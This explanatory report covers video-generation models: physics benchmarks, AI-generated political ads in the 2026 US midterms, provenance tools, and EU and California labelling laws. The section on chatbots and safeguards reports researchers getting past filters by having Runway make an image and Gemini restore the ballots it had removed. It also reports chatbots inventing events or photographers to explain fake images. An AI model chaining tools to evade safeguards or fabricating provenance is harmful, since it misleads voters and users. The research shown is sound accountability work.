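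Veo 3's performance was also uneven. On visual analogies, it could copy a change of colour or size from one object to another, but it did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations. In one symmetry task, the prompt's wording changed its single-attempt success rate by 64 percentage points. A language model also rewrites prompts before Veo receives them, and it probably solved the sudokus. It probably did not solve the mazes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve those from the image alone.

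The study makes it hard to argue that video models only replay their training clips, but it provides less evidence that they simulate physics. Veo 3 produced convincing examples of buoyancy, air resistance and burning, but the researchers judged these tasks by eye, with 12 attempts each. None of the seven measured tasks involved predicting a physical event, because the researchers thought other benchmarks already covered this.

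### Scores in 2026

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found problems with one of those benchmarks. Of the 198 Physics-IQ videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear prompts, some of them factually wrong, and 59 contained motion unrelated to the experiment. The team rewrote the prompts, following each developer's advice on how to phrase them, removed the stray motion and revised the scoring. The six models then scored as follows, with 100 again representing the agreement between two real takes:

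| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

None of the six scored much more than a third of the maximum 100. On the original version of the test, the record had risen from 29.5 to 62.6, according to Rädsch and colleagues. That rise took little more than a year, and the system that set the new record used a second model to steer the generator towards plausible physics.

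Sora 2's results in the table are from April 2026. In a single run in October 2025, shortly after its release, it scored 40.6 with the original prompts, but by December its score had fallen to 16.0. The cause is unclear. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the product, in which case a score for "Sora 2" applies only to the service as it was on the test date.

*RigidBench* (2026) compared how newer commercial models, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, depict moving solid objects. The models that ranked best on motion again did not rank best on appearance. The two versions of Seedance 2.0 followed the correct paths most closely, but their frames were the least similar to the reference videos. Wan 2.2 had the most similar frames.

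### Gravity

Gravity is one of the simplest things a physical simulator has to get right, but it is hard to measure in a generated video. If the true size of the scene is unknown, a slow fall could mean weak gravity or a large object far from the camera. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that generated objects fall too slowly and that models violate Galileo's principle that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. A small add-on to a model, trained on only 100 examples, corrected these failures and also worked in scenes it had not seen.

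This suggests that the models had learned more about gravity than their videos showed. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) supports that interpretation. It found that a model's intermediate layers could be used to tell whether a video was physically plausible, even when the same model's own videos broke the relevant physical laws. The model contains this information but does not use it reliably when generating video.

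*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models could follow specific physical conditions. It gave ten models an opening image of a simulated scene and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction and starting speed. To measure the gravity in a generated video, it replayed the scene in a physics simulator at many strengths of gravity and found the closest match. This method was off by 3.6% for physically correct videos, while the best model, MiniMax-H3, was off by 73.5%. When the prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², the motion in one of its videos matched 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's gravity.

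The models may not be able to use a number in metres per second squared, since few video captions contain one. A model could fail this test and still show ordinary falls on Earth quite well, but a simulator that cannot change gravity on request is of little use for studying anything else.

The test also showed a weakness in pixel comparisons. Because most of each scene stays still, a video that just repeated the opening frame matched the correct video's pixels better than any model's output. Targeted training again helped, and the gravity error of one version of Wan 2.2 fell from 94.9% to 69.1% after training on simulated examples.

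Google said at launch that Gemini Omni had a better understanding of gravity and fluids, but it released no benchmark results with the model. Neither *PhysResponse* nor *Physics-IQ Verified* tested Omni. RigidBench tested its predecessor, Veo 3.1, but only on solid objects. Google may well be right that Omni improves on Veo, since Veo 3 clearly improved on Veo 2 in other tasks. Google could show this by running both models on the same filmed experiments, including some with fluids behaving in unusual ways, and reporting every attempt.

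### Responding to actions

A robot that uses a simulator to plan needs to know what will happen if it pushes an object gently or hard. Li and colleagues tested video models on this with pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a sliding book knocks a can onto a shelf only if the book is moving fast enough. The best model got both halves right in 42.1% of the pairs that could be scored, but the prompts in that test described the expected outcome. With prompts that did not, no model got more than 12% right. The models were relying heavily on the text for the outcome.

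In these tests, as in ordinary text-to-video generation, the model receives its instructions once and then generates the whole clip, with no way for the user to intervene partway through. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, instead generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it, basing each new frame on the user's latest command and what came before. If the user turns left and then back, the view has to follow, and the same wall should still be there. Genie 3 can do this for a few minutes.

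That makes Genie 3 closer to the kind of simulator needed to train robots or game-playing agents, although DeepMind acknowledged that the range of actions was limited. Moving through a scene is also an easier test than changing it, because a model can learn how a room looks from different positions without learning how hard someone must push a table to move it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats as an open question whether a model can learn such things from recorded video alone or needs to act and observe the results.

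## How are generated videos used to deceive, and can viewers tell where a video came from?

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, nine months before the US presidential election. Some observers feared a wave of deepfakes, synthetic media that show real people saying or doing things they did not. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whose organisation TrueMedia worked on spotting political fakes, told the New York Times he was terrified that such a model would sway a close election. That April, the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI deepfake videos and robocalls threaten the 2024 election* (2024) listed lone individuals and the intelligence agencies of Russia, China and North Korea among those who could use AI to spread disinformation.

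*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted effects of generative AI had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. Sora played no part in the US vote because OpenAI did not release it to the public until a month later.

### Generated ads in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns were openly using generated video by the congressional and state elections of November 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 164 AI-generated ads, with an estimated $80 million spent on them (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). By 11 October the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million, most of it from Republicans (Solender, 2026, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*). Fortune reported that more than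 70% of the 220 ads did not disclose their use of AI.

After the vote, Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, put the total spent on promoting AI-generated ads at $187 million, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. That ratio implies spending of only about $60,000 in 2024, so it mainly reflects how little campaigns had used the technology before. The 2026 total was also less than 2% of all campaign ad spending, which the tracking firm AdImpact estimated in October at more than $10 billion.

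Nor do these totals measure deepfakes. An ad counts even if AI supplied only part of it, and some of the content could fool nobody. One ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, shows the Tooth Fairy running short of cash. Others put a real opponent into an invented scene, and Solender's examples differ widely in how they disclosed this:

| Person shown | Invented content | Notice that AI was used |
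|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff, Georgia | Beauty treatments | None; Georgia law does not require one |
| Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan | A family photo, and a board game with a "Death to America" card | Written and spoken |
| Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania | A speech about taxes, abortion and data centres | Spoken by the generated Shapiro |
| Kathy Hochul, New York | An upscale dinner, and an offer of drugs outside a police precinct | A line on screen about having "asked AI" for the ad |

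The El-Sayed ad has the fullest notice of the four, but a viewer who reads it learns only that AI made some or all of the ad, not which of the pictured events are invented.

### The Talarico monologue

In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's Senate campaign released a realistic ad showing a generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. The generated Talarico sits at a desk, apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis, and says that God was non-binary, was not a Christian, and called for six genders. He starts with a pen and ends with crayons, drawing his own face with a crown on an open Bible.

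The scene in the ad never happened, but its words were based on Talarico's public remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that the ad combined these remarks, removed some of their context and changed some of the wording. A voter who had not heard the original remarks could not tell which phrases were his.

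At the 20-second mark, a line at the bottom of the screen reads that AI generated "certain video content", so anyone who scrolls away sooner misses it. The line does not mention that the wording had changed. Talarico told NBC that such videos lie about a candidate and that, as a state legislator, he had tried to ban them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thought the ad might also hurt Paxton. She told Walker that people on the left and right both distrust AI, and that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on the real quotations alone.

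### Did the ads change votes?

Spending shows how hard campaigns pushed these ads but not whether the ads persuaded anyone. In late October, Dale Leal described their electoral impact as still unknown. A simple comparison of election results could not determine it, because voters also saw many other ads and news stories.

Simon and Altay attribute AI's small role in 2024 partly to the difficulty of mass persuasion and the complexity of media effects. That reasoning also applies to 2026, because voters do not become easier to persuade when ads become cheaper to make. Their evidence from 2024 is less applicable, because campaigns had barely begun to use generated video that year.

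People who see serious harm often worry about effects that don't depend on fooling viewers. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that viewers may keep their negative feelings about a politician even when they know a clip is synthetic. If so, a disclosure notice would not fully undo an ad's effect. Nate Persily, co-director of Stanford's Law AI Initiative, was more worried that people can now dismiss genuine footage as another deepfake. Counting AI-generated ads would not measure this harm, because the footage is real.

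In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, more than half of Americans were not confident that they could detect AI-generated content, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026). The survey didn't measure how well they could detect it, but it gives Persily's concern some support because people who doubt their own judgement may be easier to convince that a real recording is fake. Kreps added that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume everything is fake until someone proves otherwise.

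### How developers tried to limit misuse

In 2022 Google withheld Imagen Video and its code because its filters could catch much of the violent and explicit material but were less able to catch social biases and stereotypes. OpenAI released Sora in stages, starting with safety testers and a group of artists and film-makers. Google likewise held back speech editing when it launched Gemini Omni.

Public products also have filters that block some prompts, and rules on showing real people. OpenAI's rules for Sora 2 allowed a living person's likeness only with that person's permission. The rules initially didn't protect dead public figures, and users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request.

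Filters can also fail when the rule is clear. In July 2025 the watchdog group Media Matters reported racist videos on TikTok that users had apparently made with Veo 3. Some carried the Veo mark, and some had drawn millions of views. Google and TikTok both prohibited hateful content, and TikTok said it had removed the accounts. Such videos are hard to block partly because a prompt can describe a racist scene without using racist words. Several videos used monkeys to stand for Black people, and a filter that checks only the literal meaning of such a prompt may miss the racism.

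All these limits apply to a company's own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Wan 2.1, can run it without any filter.

### Visible marks, signed records and watermarks

Provenance measures do not try to stop anyone from making a video. They are meant to tell viewers how someone made it.

Viewers can read only visible marks, such as a logo on the picture, without a tool. These are also the easiest marks to remove, because an editor can crop them out or paint over them. OpenAI put a moving mark on Sora 2's videos, and 404 Media reported that tools to remove it appeared within about a week of the launch. Once people expect generated videos to carry a mark, a video without one may look more trustworthy.

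C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed record to a media file. The record can list the tool used to make the file, when it was made, and any later edits. The software that creates the record adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, and recompute the hash to check whether the contents have changed.

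This makes a record hard to forge, but it can still be lost. The record is stored alongside the video's images rather than in them, so a platform that converts an uploaded video to its own format can drop it, and a screen recording never copies it. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes a more durable version of the standard, which adds an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content. Software can use either one to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

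In October 2025 the Washington Post tested how eight platforms handled C2PA records by uploading a Sora video that contained them. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few viewers look. The Post used a single video, but platforms process uploads automatically, so the failures were probably not isolated.

SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, consists of tiny changes to the pixels of each frame, which a detector trained on the pattern can find. Because the mark is in the pixels, it remains when a platform discards the metadata, and Google designed it to withstand common changes such as compression and cropping. Since December 2025, people have been able to upload a short video to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's tools made it.

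SynthID's detector can only find watermarks it was designed to recognize. A positive result is good evidence that a Google model made or edited the video. A negative result could mean that the video is real, that another company's model made it, or that editing damaged the watermark, so SynthID is little help in showing that a suspicious clip is genuine.

### Can detectors and chatbots recognise AI-made media?

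After new laws in California and the European Union took effect on 2 August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies that offer generative AI, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven of them did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every image from its own company's generator. Missing an image does not necessarily make a detector useless, but this was the easiest version of the task, since each company knows how it marks its own images.

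Many people will ask a chatbot instead. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar subjects. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure. They were less reliable on details. About a third of the answers contained a factual error, according to study co-author Lawrence Norden, interviewed in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

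The researchers then used AI tools to make deceptive images, video and audio about elections, fed this material back to the chatbots, and asked whether it was authentic. Ahmed reports that most chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. Norden called the chatbots "uniformly bad". Some invented events to explain a fake image or credited it to a real photographer. Neither gave recognition rates, so it is unclear how often the chatbots failed or whether they did better on video than on images.

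These failures may come from not checking for labels rather than from poor image analysis. As generated images improve, the picture itself offers fewer clues, but a chatbot could still look for a label. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots were not doing so even after California began to require labels in images.

Gemini was a partial exception. Norden said that after 2 August it read the metadata and did better. It was also more careful, reporting what the metadata contained and advising the user to check other sources. This caution is right when a label is missing, because a fake may have lost its label or never had one.

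The Brennan Center also tested whether safeguards would stop people from making such fakes. Its October follow-up, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), covered six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. OpenAI's ChatGPT now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had sometimes produced before. Gemini no longer put a visible mark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

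The researchers easily got around other safeguards by combining two tools. When they asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. They then gave that image to Gemini, which put the ballots back. These examples concern still images, and a video generator might respond differently to the same prompts.

### Labelling duties in the European Union

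Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, images, video and text. The people or organisations that use a generator, called deployers, must tell people when they are seeing a deepfake.

Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted that July, delayed the marking duty for existing systems. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). These systems included Gemini Omni, launched in May. Newer systems had to comply from August, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*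 that the delay did not apply to the disclosure of deepfakes. The law firm Cobalt adds that providers need not mark content already in circulation before 2 August.

The Act exempts providers from marking the results of standard editing. Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private citizen who posts a deepfake of a candidate has no disclosure duty under Article 50, although the provider should still have marked the file.

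A political campaign would normally count as a deployer. The Act requires disclosure by the time a person is first exposed to the content, so a notice that appears after 20 seconds, like the one in Paxton's ad, would probably come too late.

### Labelling duties in California

The United States had no federal law specifically about AI in political ads. Solender counted four states that prohibited certain uses of deepfakes in those ads and 27 more that required some disclosure.

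California's AI Transparency Act instead regulates the companies that make generators. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and Senate Bill 1000, which took effect on 30 September, rewrote much of it. The bill's text, as published by CalMatters (2026), requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". C2PA metadata alone would probably not meet that requirement, so providers may also need an invisible watermark.

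Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares the old and new versions of the Act. The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers any generative system open to the public in California. An exemption that had applied to film, television, streaming and video games now applies only to certain video games. Systems designed mainly to assist people with disabilities are exempt until 2029, and minor changes such as cropping or colour correction do not require a disclosure.

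The new version no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label, so viewers need software to find the hidden one. Each provider must make a free verification tool available, but the tool only has to recognise that provider's own output. Someone with a clip of unknown origin might have to try one company's tool after another. The penalty for a violation is $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million over a year, which is a small sum for the largest providers.

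From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to detect provenance data and show it to users instead of removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), which summarizes an earlier amendment. This addresses the problem the Washington Post found. From the same date, websites that host downloadable models may not knowingly offer ones that leave out the required disclosures.

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the larger plan as labelling all generated content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently online. The labelling of real content begins in 2028, when makers of new cameras and phones must let users attach provenance data to what they record. A person accused of faking a genuine video could then point to a signed record from the camera, if it had survived.
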